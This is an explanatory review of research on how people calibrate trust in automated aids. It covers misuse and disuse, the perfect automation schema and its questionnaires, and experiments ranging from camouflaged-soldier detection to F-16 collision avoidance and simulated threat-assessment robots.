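# Calibrating trust in automation: individual differences, the perfect automation schema, and why people over- or under-trust machines

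## What it means for trust to match a machine's reliability

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors research, in which psychologists and engineers study how people work with machines. Automation is technology that does part of a task a person would otherwise do, whether gathering data, interpreting it, choosing an action or carrying it out. Examples include autopilots and programs that mark suspicious spots on X-rays. Many experiments in the field involve aids, which give a person a recommendation or an alert and leave the decision to them. An aid's reliability is the share of cases in which it is right. That share is rarely 100%, so the person has to judge when to follow the aid.

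People trust machines both too much and too little. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which much of the later work builds on, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already named the first failure misuse, which is relying on an aid when one should not, and the second disuse, which is failing to rely on it when one should.

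Labels like "over-reliance" describe an error without explaining it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) object that such words suggest a cause, and so encourage organisations to retrain the operator when the error may have had other sources. One proposed cause is the perfect automation schema, a belief that machines work flawlessly or not at all. Testing this proposal requires defining trust and how much of it is appropriate.

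### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Someone with nothing to lose from a machine's mistake isn't vulnerable and has no need to trust it. As Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) note in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, the level of trust then hardly matters. This is a reason to be a little wary of laboratory tasks in which participants lose only a few points for an error.

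Other researchers define trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, finds no agreed definition in the literature and offers one under which using the machine can serve as a measure of trust. Lee and See distinguish trust from use. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is an attitude, while reliance, meaning that the person follows the aid or leaves the task to it, is a behaviour.

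An operator may trust an aid and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. Drnec and colleagues cite experiments in which people reported high trust and then chose to work by hand, and others in which people with low trust relied on a poor machine anyway, particularly under a heavy workload. The same gap between trust and use has appeared with AI assistants for programmers. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise studies that treat the rate at which programmers accept generated code as a measure of their trust. They point out that many developers use these tools despite doubting their accuracy.

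### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three measures to describe a good match between trust and capability. One of them, calibration, is how closely a person's trust in an aid matches what the aid can do. On a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Over-trust lies above the line and may lead to misuse, while under-trust lies below it and may lead to disuse.

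Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who trusts every aid as though it were right 80% of the time will be perfectly calibrated, by luck, when using an aid with 80% reliability. But their trust will stay the same with an aid that is 60% or 95% reliable, so they have no resolution. Another person might overestimate every aid by 15 points but still register each change in full, which is good resolution with poor calibration. An experiment that measures trust once, with one aid, cannot show whether a person's trust would change with the aid's reliability.

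Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between parts of a machine and between situations. Functional specificity concerns the parts. For example, a pilot may rightly trust an autopilot to hold altitude but doubt it during a descent. Temporal specificity concerns moments and situations, so trust in a camera-based warning system would drop when fog comes in and recover when it lifts. When specificity is low, a person has one general level of trust for the whole machine at all times.

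The diagonal on the graph makes sense only if trust and capability share a scale, and there is no obvious way to convert a questionnaire answer of five out of seven into a percentage of correct recommendations. People also base their trust on more than reliability. Lee and See distinguish a machine's performance (what it does, and how dependably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They argue that trust based on just one of these can be volatile, which would help to explain why trust in automation sometimes survives errors and sometimes collapses after them.

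### Where people differ

In a 2015 review of 101 papers on trust in automation, Hoff and Bashir sorted the variation they found into three layers. Dispositional trust, or propensity to trust, is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, regardless of the machine or setting. Situational trust depends on circumstances. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) lists outside influences on it, such as task difficulty, workload and risk, and personal ones, such as self-confidence, expertise and mood. Learned trust comes from experience, and Hoff and Bashir divide it into two kinds. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024) explains that initial learned trust draws on what a person knows before first using a system, such as a brand's reputation or experience with similar systems, while dynamic learned trust changes as the person watches the system work.

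*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives examples of the dispositional layer of trust. Studies have found Mexican citizens more likely than US citizens to trust automated decision aids, and older adults more likely to have well-calibrated trust in them. These group averages do little to explain why two people of the same age and country form different opinions of the same aid after watching it make the same mistakes.

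Individual differences can affect how much a person trusts a machine at first and how they interpret new evidence about it. Lee and See note several experiments in which some people's trust changed greatly as a machine's capability changed while other people's barely moved, so resolution seems to vary from person to person. Trusting people are not necessarily gullible. In research on trust between people, those with a high propensity to trust predicted the trustworthiness of others better than suspicious people did. Lee and See suggest that trusting people might also adjust better to machines, though they offer this as something to investigate. The perfect automation schema would raise trust before the first use and give the first error more weight.

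### The four outcomes of an alert

An alerting aid watches for what researchers call a signal, which is an event such as an engine fault, a weapon in a bag, or an enemy vehicle. The aid is right when it sounds an alert for a signal that is present (a hit) or stays silent when there is no signal (a correct rejection). It is wrong when it stays silent despite a signal (a miss) or sounds an alert without one (a false alarm).

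*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) works through an example in which an aid judges 100 cases, 40 of which contain a signal. The aid has 32 hits and 8 misses on those 40, and 24 false alarms and 36 correct rejections on the other 60. It is right in 68 of the 100 cases, so its reliability is 68%. However, only 32 of its 56 alerts are correct (57%), compared with 36 of its 44 silences (82%). A person whose trust matched the aid's overall reliability of 68% would therefore trust its alerts too much and its silences too little.

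Researchers who study alerts therefore distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alert sounds, from reliance, which is taking no action when it is silent. This sense of reliance is narrower than Lee and See's. Designers can trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold at which the alert sounds, and they have generally preferred false alarms.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) measured how false alarms and misses each affect pilots' performance. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alert, one had a perfect alert, and two had alerts that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. When the pilots were busy inspecting a target, those without an alert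 caught 92% of the failures, those with the miss-prone alert caught 58%, and those with the false-alarm-prone alert caught 42%.

Eye tracking helps explain the figures. After an alert, pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges within about 4 seconds, as quickly as those with the perfect aid, while pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds. The miss-prone aid had a different drawback, which was that its users spent more of their viewing time on the gauges during quiet periods, 18.6% compared with 13% for pilots with no alert. Each group had only around ten pilots, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern.

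The usual estimate is that an aid must be about 70% reliable to be worth having. It comes from a 2007 analysis in which Wickens and Dixon pooled 35 data points from 20 studies and compared people's performance with and without an aid. As Schuler summarises the result, an aid helped more than it hurt when its reliability was above 70%, and below that people did worse than they would have without it.

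The figure is useful as a rule of thumb, but it does not hold in every case. Reliability explained only 41% of the variation in the pooled results. The analysis did not examine whether people could check an alert against further information, and a single reliability figure combines false alarms with misses. Workload also matters. In the drone experiment, the 60% reliable aids that badly hurt performance under high workload did no harm when workload was low. In those quiet periods, every group caught every failure, and pilots with an imperfect alert responded in just over 3 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for pilots without one. The threshold must also depend on how well the person does the task unaided.

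### Why reliance should not copy the reliability figure

Suppose a person working alone is right in 75 of 100 cases, and an automated aid is right in 85. The person knows both figures but can't tell which cases the aid gets wrong. How often should they follow it?

Suppose a person would get 75 of 100 cases right alone and the aid gets 85 right. Following the aid every time is not over-trusting it, at least if the person knows only these overall rates, because it gives 85 correct answers. If they instead match its reliability by following it in a random 85% of cases and use their own judgment in the rest, they can expect 0.85 × 85 + 0.15 × 75 = 83.5. In general, a person who follows the aid in a random share *p* of cases can expect 75 + 10*p* correct answers, which is highest when *p* is 1. If the aid were right in only 65 cases, the formula would be 75 − 10*p*, and the best policy would be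 to ignore it. So trust may rise smoothly with reliability, but the best policy switches from never following the aid to always following it once the aid is more accurate than the person.

The answer changes if the person can tell which cases the aid gets wrong. Suppose they still follow the aid in 85 of 100 cases, but the 15 they decide themselves include 10 of its 15 errors. The aid is then right in 80 of the 85 cases where they follow it. If they get the usual 75% of the other 15 right, they add 11.25 correct answers, for a total of 91.25. If they pick out all 15 errors, the total is 96.25.

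| What the person does | Cases in which they follow the aid | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 0 | 75 |
| Always follows it | 100 | 85 |
| Follows it in a random 85% of cases | 85 | 83.5 |
| Sets it aside in 15 cases, 10 of them its errors | 85 | 91.25 |
| Sets it aside in exactly the 15 cases it gets wrong | 85 | 96.25 |

The last three rows have the same rate of reliance and differ by almost 13 correct answers, so an experimenter who records only how often people follow an aid will miss most of what matters. The gain does depend on the person being good at the cases that defeat the machine. If the aid fails on blurred images and the person cannot read those images either, spotting its errors brings them little. (A yes-or-no question is the exception, because knowing that the aid is wrong gives away the answer.)

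People do not seem to find the best policy. In Bartlett and McCarley (2017), *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, 113 participants across three experiments judged whether speckled images contained more blue or more orange, with and without an aid they knew to be right 93% of the time. If the two colours came up equally often, the participants' hit and false-alarm rates imply that they were right roughly 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have done better by always copying the aid. Their ability to tell the colours apart came closest to what a person would achieve by deferring to the aid in a random 93% of cases, a strategy known as probability matching. They were probably not following exactly that strategy, since their answers leaned towards the aid's much less than it predicts.

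In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed a number with each answer, and participants were told that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be correct. Participants who saw this number in the first experiment gained no more from the aid than those in the second, who did not see it.

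## The camouflaged-soldier experiments and the origin of the perfect automation schema

In psychology, a schema is a set of expectations about a kind of thing that a person applies to each new example. The perfect automation schema began as an explanation for a puzzling result at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues had students search photographs for a camouflaged soldier, with advice from either a machine or another person. The students thought the machine was the better adviser, yet they were less likely to use its good advice than a person's.

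The research had a military purpose. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) tried to explain why people fail to use aids that would help them. They mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned their automated systems off. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) proposed the perfect automation schema after three experiments with nearly 275 students in all. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Pierce, Beck and others (2003) reported three more studies on how trust changes after people see an aid make errors.

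### The task

Participants looked at about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma. Half of the slides showed one soldier, sometimes in plain view and sometimes well hidden. After seeing each slide for about three-quarters of a second, participants said whether a soldier was there and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

The aid was a "contrast detector", which the experimenters described as a computer program that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. It displayed the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Importantly, participants saw this result before answering in some experiments and only afterwards in others.

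### High expectations, low reliance

To find out what people expect of an aid before they use it, the researchers told half of the participants in one experiment that they would see the contrast detector's decisions, and the other half that they would see the previous participant's decisions. Both groups heard that their aid was not perfect. The students then predicted how many errors it would make on the 200 slides. On average, they predicted 14 errors (93% correct) for the machine and 46 (77% correct) for the person. Guessing alone would be correct 50% of the time.

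The students clearly expected more of the machine, although the human they compared it with was only another student who saw each slide just as briefly. But their average prediction for the machine was 93%, and someone who believed that machines work flawlessly or not at all should have predicted no errors, or else dismissed a machine that the experimenters had already called imperfect. The averages therefore support the part of the schema about high expectations, but they are no evidence for all-or-none thinking.

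Other experiments tested whether students would use the aid when a reward depended on it. The students judged each slide before seeing the contrast detector's answer. At the end, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the aid had each made. Each student then chose whether to be rewarded for their own decisions or the aid's, and received a 50-cent cafeteria coupon for every correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials.

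Because the choice covered all ten trials at once, students could earn the most by picking whichever had the better record, themselves or the aid. Yet 81% of the students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate chose their own decisions. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite an experiment by Moes and others (1999) in which 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had. The stakes were small, though. If a student had been right on 70% of the slides and the aid on 85%, choosing the aid would have earned the student an extra 75 cents on average.

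Self-reliance was common with both kinds of aid, but in the 2002 paper Dzindolet and colleagues found more disuse of automated aids than of human ones. The students' stated opinions would suggest the opposite, and the schema was meant to explain this result.

In one experiment, 44% of students with a human aid wrote that they relied on themselves out of a kind of moral obligation, compared with 17% of those with an automated aid. One student felt that payment for their own performance was more "fair". Students with a human aid had an additional reason to refuse help, so fairness cannot easily explain why automated aids fared worse. Only 23% of the participants in one of the experiments gave as a reason that they trusted the aid less than themselves.

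### When the aid answers first

The result was different when participants viewed the same kind of slides but saw the aid's verdict before giving their own. The researchers told each group that the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Participants erred 27% of the time when the aid was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that participants were more likely to misuse the aid than to disuse it, whatever its reliability.

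The researchers attribute this to automation bias, Mosier and Skitka's term for the habit of using a machine's answer as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information. A person who has already committed to an answer can't take this shortcut, which would explain why disuse appeared when the aid answered second. The evidence is indirect, as the researchers acknowledge, because the two sets of experiments differed in what they measured as well as in the order of events. One set recorded an answer to every slide, while the other recorded a single choice at the end.

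The conclusion that misuse was more common also depends on how one counts. With a 90% reliable aid and 200 slides, the aid is wrong on 20 and right on 180. Error rates of 27% and 13% would then give about 5 mistakes on the slides where the aid was wrong, and about 23 on those where it was right. Most of the mistakes would come from failing to use good advice. With a 60% reliable aid, the figures would be about 22 and 16, so misuse would dominate. (These counts are only illustrative, because the rates come from a signal detection analysis and cover all three groups together.)

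Participants did not rely more on the better aids, which suggests poor resolution. If people give advice roughly the same weight regardless of its quality, they will waste more of it as it improves. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 127 people who did a signal detection task with and without an aid. They used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. This kind of disuse can occur without a collapse of trust after an error.

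### From a high expectation to disuse

Dzindolet and colleagues proposed in 2002 that people expect a machine to be close to perfect. In their account, a machine's error conflicts with this expectation, so people notice and remember it more than they would the same error by a human adviser. Because the machine's errors come to mind so easily, people underestimate how often it is right and stop using it.

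In the 2001 framework, whether people use an aid depends on its perceived utility, which is how reliable they think it is compared with themselves. Suppose the aid makes 30 errors in 200 slides and the person makes 50. If the person remembers the aid making 60 errors, they will prefer their own judgment, as the schema predicts. But they will also prefer it if they count the aid's 30 errors correctly and believe they made only 20 themselves. Disuse alone therefore doesn't show that a person has misjudged the aid. Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to misjudge their own performance too, since people tend to overrate their abilities.

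The schema does not easily explain the 81% figure. Those students knew the aid had performed far better, so they did not need to estimate its reliability from memory. If the schema causes disuse only by distorting that estimate, the feedback should have eliminated disuse. It did not, though feedback does help. Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found in 2000 that telling participants about the aid's superior performance, after each trial or at the end, reduced disuse.

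Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish appraisal errors from action errors. An operator makes an appraisal error by misjudging the value of the aid or of working by hand, and an action error by knowingly choosing the option with the lower expected outcome. The schema is meant to explain appraisal errors, but many of the students who kept to their own decisions after feedback seem to have made action errors. "Error" may be too strong a word in some cases, since a student who gives up 75 cents so that their own work will count may be getting what they want.

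Some evidence also goes against the claim that high expectations lead people to underestimate an aid. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) still offer the schema as a possible reason why people underestimate imperfect aids, but they also describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers that fits it poorly. Participants in a simulated warehouse heard that their aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, though it was 75% reliable for everyone. The groups that expected 60% and 75% underestimated its reliability, while the group that expected 90% estimated it more accurately.

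If high expectations make errors seem more serious, the 90% group should have given the lowest estimates. Perhaps the errors lowered everyone's estimates, and the 90% group's high starting figure offset the drop. The experiment doesn't refute the schema, because an announced figure differs from a general belief about machines, but it makes it harder to assume that people who expect more of an aid will underrate it more.

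### Explaining why the aid might err

In the studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, students again searched the Fort Sill slides with an automated aid, which they at first considered trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

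A program that looks for contrasts suggesting a human being will sometimes mistake a shadow for a soldier. A student who doesn't know this may decide that the program doesn't work when it reports a soldier in an empty field, but an explanation could help the student treat the error as an expected weakness in a program that is useful most of the time. This fits the schema, because the explanation replaces an expectation of perfection with an expectation of certain failures. It also fits Lee and See's view that trust based on performance alone is volatile, since the explanation gives the student some understanding of the program's process.

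The rise in unwarranted trust is harder to reconcile with the idea that people underestimate aids because errors stand out too much. An explanation that corrects that problem should raise trust only to the right level, but it raised trust whether or not the aid deserved it. This improves calibration for a good aid that people had under-trusted, but worsens it for a poor one.

One likely reason is that people can know why an aid errs without knowing how often it errs. Two programs may both mistake shadows for soldiers, one on 5% of slides and the other on 40%, and the same explanation would be true of both. The explanation would be more useful if it helped people recognise the slides on which they should ignore the aid. But people can come to trust the aid more in general without recognising those slides, and they may simply have taken the explanation as an excuse for its mistakes.

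### Errors on easy tasks

Errors on easy tasks can damage trust in an aid more than errors on difficult ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, whose work Zhang and colleagues cite on this point, ran two experiments in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. The second compared an aid that erred only on difficult trials with one that also erred on easy trials, and varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms. In both experiments, participants who had seen easy errors trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials. In the first experiment, they did so even though the aid missed no targets on those trials.

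This conflicts with a strict version of the schema, in which a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work. Any error would then show that the machine doesn't work, so a miss on a difficult trial should do as much harm as a miss on an easy one. The result can still seem to support the schema, because a mistake that anyone could have avoided is especially damaging to a belief in perfect machines.

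A defender of the schema could reply that people often fail to notice an aid's errors on difficult trials. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors on easy trials matter more because they are more noticeable. The reply is plausible for the soldier task. In the basic procedure, participants learned at most the aid's total number of errors, and only at the end, so they could recognize a particular error only if they had seen for themselves whether a soldier was there.

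The rival account is that an error on an easy slide is better evidence that an aid is poor. Suppose an aid is equally likely to be good or poor. A good one errs on 1% of easy slides and 20% of hard ones, while a poor one errs on 20% of easy slides and 40% of hard ones. An error on an easy slide is then 20 times as likely to come from a poor aid as from a good one, so a user who sees one should think the aid has a 20 in 21 chance (95%) of being poor. An error on a hard slide is only twice as likely to come from a poor aid, so the chance rises to 2 in 3 (67%). This user loses much more trust after an easy error than after a hard one, without having believed that machines are perfect.

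Both accounts can explain the result, but the rival account needs fewer assumptions, because the schema has to be combined with a claim about which errors people notice. An experimenter could test between the two by announcing every error as it happened. If easy errors still did more harm, the reason could not be that people were more likely to notice them.

Still, reasoning about competence can mislead people. The user in the example assumes that slides that are hard for people are also hard for the machine. That assumption is usually safe with a human colleague, but a contrast detector might miss a soldier in plain view against a background of the same brightness and then find one that no student could see. Users who carry their distrust over to difficult slides may be ranking difficulty as a person would. The belief that machines find the same slides hard is also false, but it differs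 from the belief that machines are perfect.

### What the schema predicts about individuals

The soldier experiments compared groups and did not measure how strongly each student held the schema. A fall in average trust could therefore hide very different reactions. If average trust drops from six to four on a seven-point scale, everyone may have lost two points, or half of the students may have lost four points while the rest lost none. The schema can explain individual differences only if something like the second pattern occurs and trust falls most among those who believed most firmly in perfect automation.

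People with a strong schema should therefore trust an aid more at first and lose more trust after it errs. If the loss is large enough, they will end up trusting it less than people who expected little of it. People with a strong schema should also react less sharply to the same errors from a human adviser and benefit most from an explanation of why the aid might err, though the original studies did not test these two predictions.

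Later accounts sometimes credit the original studies with more than they found. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) write that Dzindolet's team observed greater declines in trust among users with stronger schemas. But in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015), Merritt and others had presented the same idea as a hypothesis and noted that no measure of the schema existed.

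Initial trust can't substitute for such a measure either. On a seven-point scale, someone who starts at seven can lose six points, while someone who starts at three can lose only two. The most trusting people would therefore tend to show the largest falls even if the schema played no role. A fair test needs a separate questionnaire about beliefs that participants answer before they use the aid, and the 2015 paper introduced one.

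It also needs a record of what people do, because a fall in trust may not change their behaviour. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of the plant's three subsystems manually or automatically, and one subsystem failed from time to time. Some participants favoured manual control and others automation, but they rarely switched during a session, even after a failure.

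## Questionnaires for the schema, tested on students, F-16 pilots and robot users

Merritt, Unnerstall, Lee and Huber wrote the first questionnaire for the perfect automation schema and tested it in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. They divided the schema into high expectations, the belief that automation performs almost perfectly, and all-or-none thinking, the belief that it either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and receive a separate score for each belief.

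The questionnaire includes statements about high expectations, such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions," and about all-or-none thinking, such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken." Merritt and colleagues quote both in their 2019 paper, for which 475 people filled in the questionnaire online.

A person can agree with either statement and reject the other. Someone may think machines are nearly always right and still tolerate an occasional mistake, or may expect machines to fail often and blame each failure on a defect. Only a person who agrees with both statements holds the schema as Dzindolet and her colleagues first described it.

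### Which belief predicts the loss of trust

In each of the two 2015 studies, participants answered the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported how much they trusted them. Those who scored higher on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aids made errors, but high expectations did not predict the loss. The researchers concluded that all-or-none thinking on its own may be the best measure of the schema.

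This supports the prediction that people who hold the schema react more strongly to errors, but it fits poorly with the original explanation. If errors hurt trust because they contradict a high expectation, the people who expected the most should have lost the most trust. In these studies, the loss of trust depended on how people interpreted an error rather than on how much it should have surprised them.

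The finding is also nearly circular, because people who agree that a machine that errs is broken then report trusting a machine less after watching it err. It does show that people apply a general belief about machines to a particular one, which they might not have done. But it doesn't show that, as the original account proposed, they remember a machine's errors too well or underestimate how often it is right.

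The scores for high expectations and all-or-none thinking were also only weakly related. Their correlations in the two 2015 samples were 0.05 and 0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a value near 0 means that one score barely helps predict the other. The researchers therefore suggested treating them as separate constructs, the term for the traits or beliefs that a questionnaire is supposed to measure.

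### Internal consistency and the updated scale

Questionnaires use several statements for one belief because any single answer is partly accidental. A respondent may misread a word, or think of a cash machine for one statement and a self-driving car for the next. If the statements measure the same belief, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others, and internal consistency is the degree to which they do. Researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form, for *k* statements with an average correlation of *r*, the formula is:

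alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Four statements with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.63. If the average correlation is 0.6, alpha rises to 0.86. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.70.

In the 2019 sample, alpha was 0.69 for high expectations and 0.64 for all-or-none thinking, figures that Merritt and colleagues call inadequate. A six-statement questionnaire on propensity to trust machines reached 0.89 with the same people, so careless respondents were probably not the main problem. The schema figures vary between samples, however. Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, cite their own earlier work, in which both halves of the schema questionnaire had an alpha of 0.82.

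Low consistency matters because random error in the scores makes any real relationship look weaker. With an alpha of 0.64, a true correlation of 0.40 between all-or-none thinking and trust would appear as about 0.32, even if the researchers measured trust perfectly. A weak result could therefore mean that the belief has little effect or that the questionnaire measures it poorly.

In *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023) tried to improve the scale. They wrote new statements for both beliefs and, in a first study, looked for groups of statements that people answered similarly. In a second study, they checked that the same groups appeared among new respondents. The updated scale had acceptable consistency in both studies.

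Gibson and colleagues then compared how well the old and new scales predicted three outcomes: how trustworthy people judged a system to be, whether they intended to rely on it, and whether they endorsed its use. The new scale did about as well as the old one, but the researchers still recommend it because it is more consistent.

Improving the scale's consistency from an alpha of 0.64 to 0.85 would raise an observed correlation of 0.27 only to about 0.31, a difference that is hard to detect without a very large sample. Even a perfectly consistent scale would raise it only to 0.34. The comparison is therefore no reason to go back to the old scale, but random error in that scale was probably not obscuring a strong relationship either.

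A high alpha also doesn't guarantee that a scale measures what it is supposed to. A scale made of four paraphrases of "machines are reliable" would have an excellent alpha, but it would not measure what a person thinks after a machine fails.

### How common the schema is

Some writers treat the schema as something most people have. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose their excess trust after any error. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024) describes this assumption as common among people who have not yet seen a machine at work.

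The questionnaire scores do not support this. In the 2019 sample, the average was 2.65 for high expectations and 2.70 for all-or-none thinking, both below the scale's midpoint of 3. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, only about 2% of respondents averaged 4 ("agree") or more on high expectations, and about 4% on all-or-none thinking. The same people averaged 3.92 on propensity to trust machines, so most of them were well disposed towards machines without thinking them perfect.

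With so few firm believers in a sample, a study of the schema mostly compares people who reject it with people who are undecided. Any correlation can still be real, but it is weak evidence about what a firm believer would do.

A schema may still affect people who don't put it into words. Someone could deny that machines are always accurate and yet be startled whenever a calculator is wrong, and few people would endorse a statement containing the word "always" anyway. But if the schema doesn't show up in what people say about machines, researchers need another way to find out who has it. Otherwise, they can only infer it from the loss of trust that it is supposed to explain.

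### F-16 pilots and simulated robots

Lyons and Guznov (2019), in *Individual differences in human–machine trust*, expected people with a stronger perfect automation schema to trust machines more, which is one of the schema's two predictions. In their first two studies, people worked with a robot in a simulator. For the third, they surveyed F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control and pulls the aircraft up when it calculates that a crash into the ground is imminent.

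Lyons, Ho and colleagues describe collisions between properly functioning aircraft and the ground as a significant cause of pilot deaths in military aviation. A pilot who trusts the system therefore risks far more than a participant in a laboratory task.

In all three studies, people with higher expectations of automation reported more trust, but all-or-none thinking was not positively related to trust. This reverses the 2015 result, in which all-or-none thinking was the useful part of the schema. Lyons and Guznov therefore suggested that high expectations might be the more useful measure for research on trust.

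The difference may be partly because the pilots' system rarely acts. Auto-GCAS "does not interfere very often", according to an article from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education, so a pilot may make many flights without seeing it act. All-or-none thinking is a belief about what an error means, so it should have little effect on trust in a machine whose errors people seldom see. A general opinion of automation can have more effect, because the pilot has less experience of this particular system.

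High expectations and trust may be linked partly because the questions used to measure them overlap. People who say that automated systems are dependable will probably say the same of any particular system. For example, in a survey of about 500 Italians, Carretta, Cucinelli and colleagues (2024, *Expectations of bank automation*) found that those with a stronger schema were more likely to think automated banking systems efficient and less prone to error than bank employees. The result could have been different, since people who admire machines in general may still want a person to handle their money. But it only links one expectation to another and doesn't show what happens after an error.

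A correlation also doesn't show whether the schema or the trust came first. A pilot who has heard of Auto-GCAS saving a colleague may come to expect more of automation generally, so trust in one system could have raised the schema score.

### A robot that looks for threats

Lin and colleagues studied 118 students at an American university. Each student played a soldier checking a route for a convoy with a robot's help, and made 24 stops in a simulated town. At each stop, the student looked at the scene for about 20 seconds, then read the robot's verdict, safe or threatening, and the reason for it. Half of the students read physical reasons, such as an X-ray image of a weapon, and the other half read psychological ones, such as facial temperatures that suggested stress.

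The students rated how confident they were in the robot's assessment and how likely they were to act on its recommendation, both from 1 to 5. Lin and colleagues averaged these ratings over all the scenes into one trust score per student. Nobody told the students whether the robot was right, so they could only compare its verdict with what they saw, such as broken windows, abandoned bags and angry people. Trust was around 4 when the verdict matched the visible danger and about 2.5 when it clashed.

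Students who scored higher on all-or-none thinking trusted the robot less. The correlation was −0.27, so all-or-none thinking accounted for about 7% of the variation in trust. It still predicted trust when the analysis included the students' answers to several other questionnaires about robots. Lin and colleagues count it and a negative attitude towards interacting with robots as the two most robust predictors they found. The two were nearly unrelated, so all-or-none thinking was distinct from dislike of robots. High expectations did not predict trust in the robot (the correlation was −0.07).

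The finding depends on how the researchers measured trust, which is a serious weakness. After the last scene, the students also filled in an established trust questionnaire, estimating the percentage of the time that the robot had shown qualities such as being responsible. All-or-none thinking had a correlation of only −0.09 with this measure, too small to distinguish from chance. Lin and colleagues describe the associations as similar for the two measures of trust, which is fair for several of their questionnaires but not for the one on all-or-none thinking.

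They also suggest that people may be stricter with a robot they see as a tool than with one they see as a teammate. The correlation was −0.41 among students who read physical reasons and −0.14 among those who read psychological ones. Only the first was statistically significant, but this does not show that the two groups differ. The researchers tested the gap directly and acknowledge that, with 59 students in each group, it could easily be due to chance.

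### The level of trust and its fall

The studies did not all measure the same thing, so their seemingly contradictory results may be compatible. For example, if two people rate their trust in an aid on a seven-point scale before and after it makes an error, one might go from 6 to 4 and the other from 5.5 to 4.5. Both average 5, so a study of average trust would find no difference between them, although the first person's trust fell twice as much. A belief can therefore predict how far trust falls without predicting its average level.

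| Study | Chance to see errors | What the researchers related to the schema | High expectations | All-or-none thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* | The aids made errors | Fall in trust | No link | Larger fall |
| Lyons and Guznov, pilots | The system seldom intervenes | Level of trust | Higher trust | No positive link |
| Lin and colleagues | Some verdicts clashed with the scene | Average trust over 24 scenes | No link | Lower trust |

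The results for all-or-none thinking fit together reasonably well. If the belief matters only once a machine seems to have failed, it should predict a fall in trust after errors, have little relation to trust in a system that rarely acts, and be associated with lower average trust in a robot whose verdicts sometimes look wrong. This explanation also fits the earlier work that Lin and colleagues cite, in which people read short descriptions of robots at work instead of watching one, and those with a stronger schema trusted the robots more.

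But the robot experiment is a fairly indirect test, because the robot's verdict plainly clashed with the scene at only two of the 24 stops. It called one calm scene threatening and one alarming scene safe. Another eight scenes were ambiguous. Judging by the spread of the ratings, a student whose all-or-none score was one standard deviation above average gave trust ratings about an eighth of a point lower than an average student. If the whole difference came from the two clashing scenes, that student would have had to rate the robot about 1.5 points lower in each, which is hard to believe on a five-point scale.

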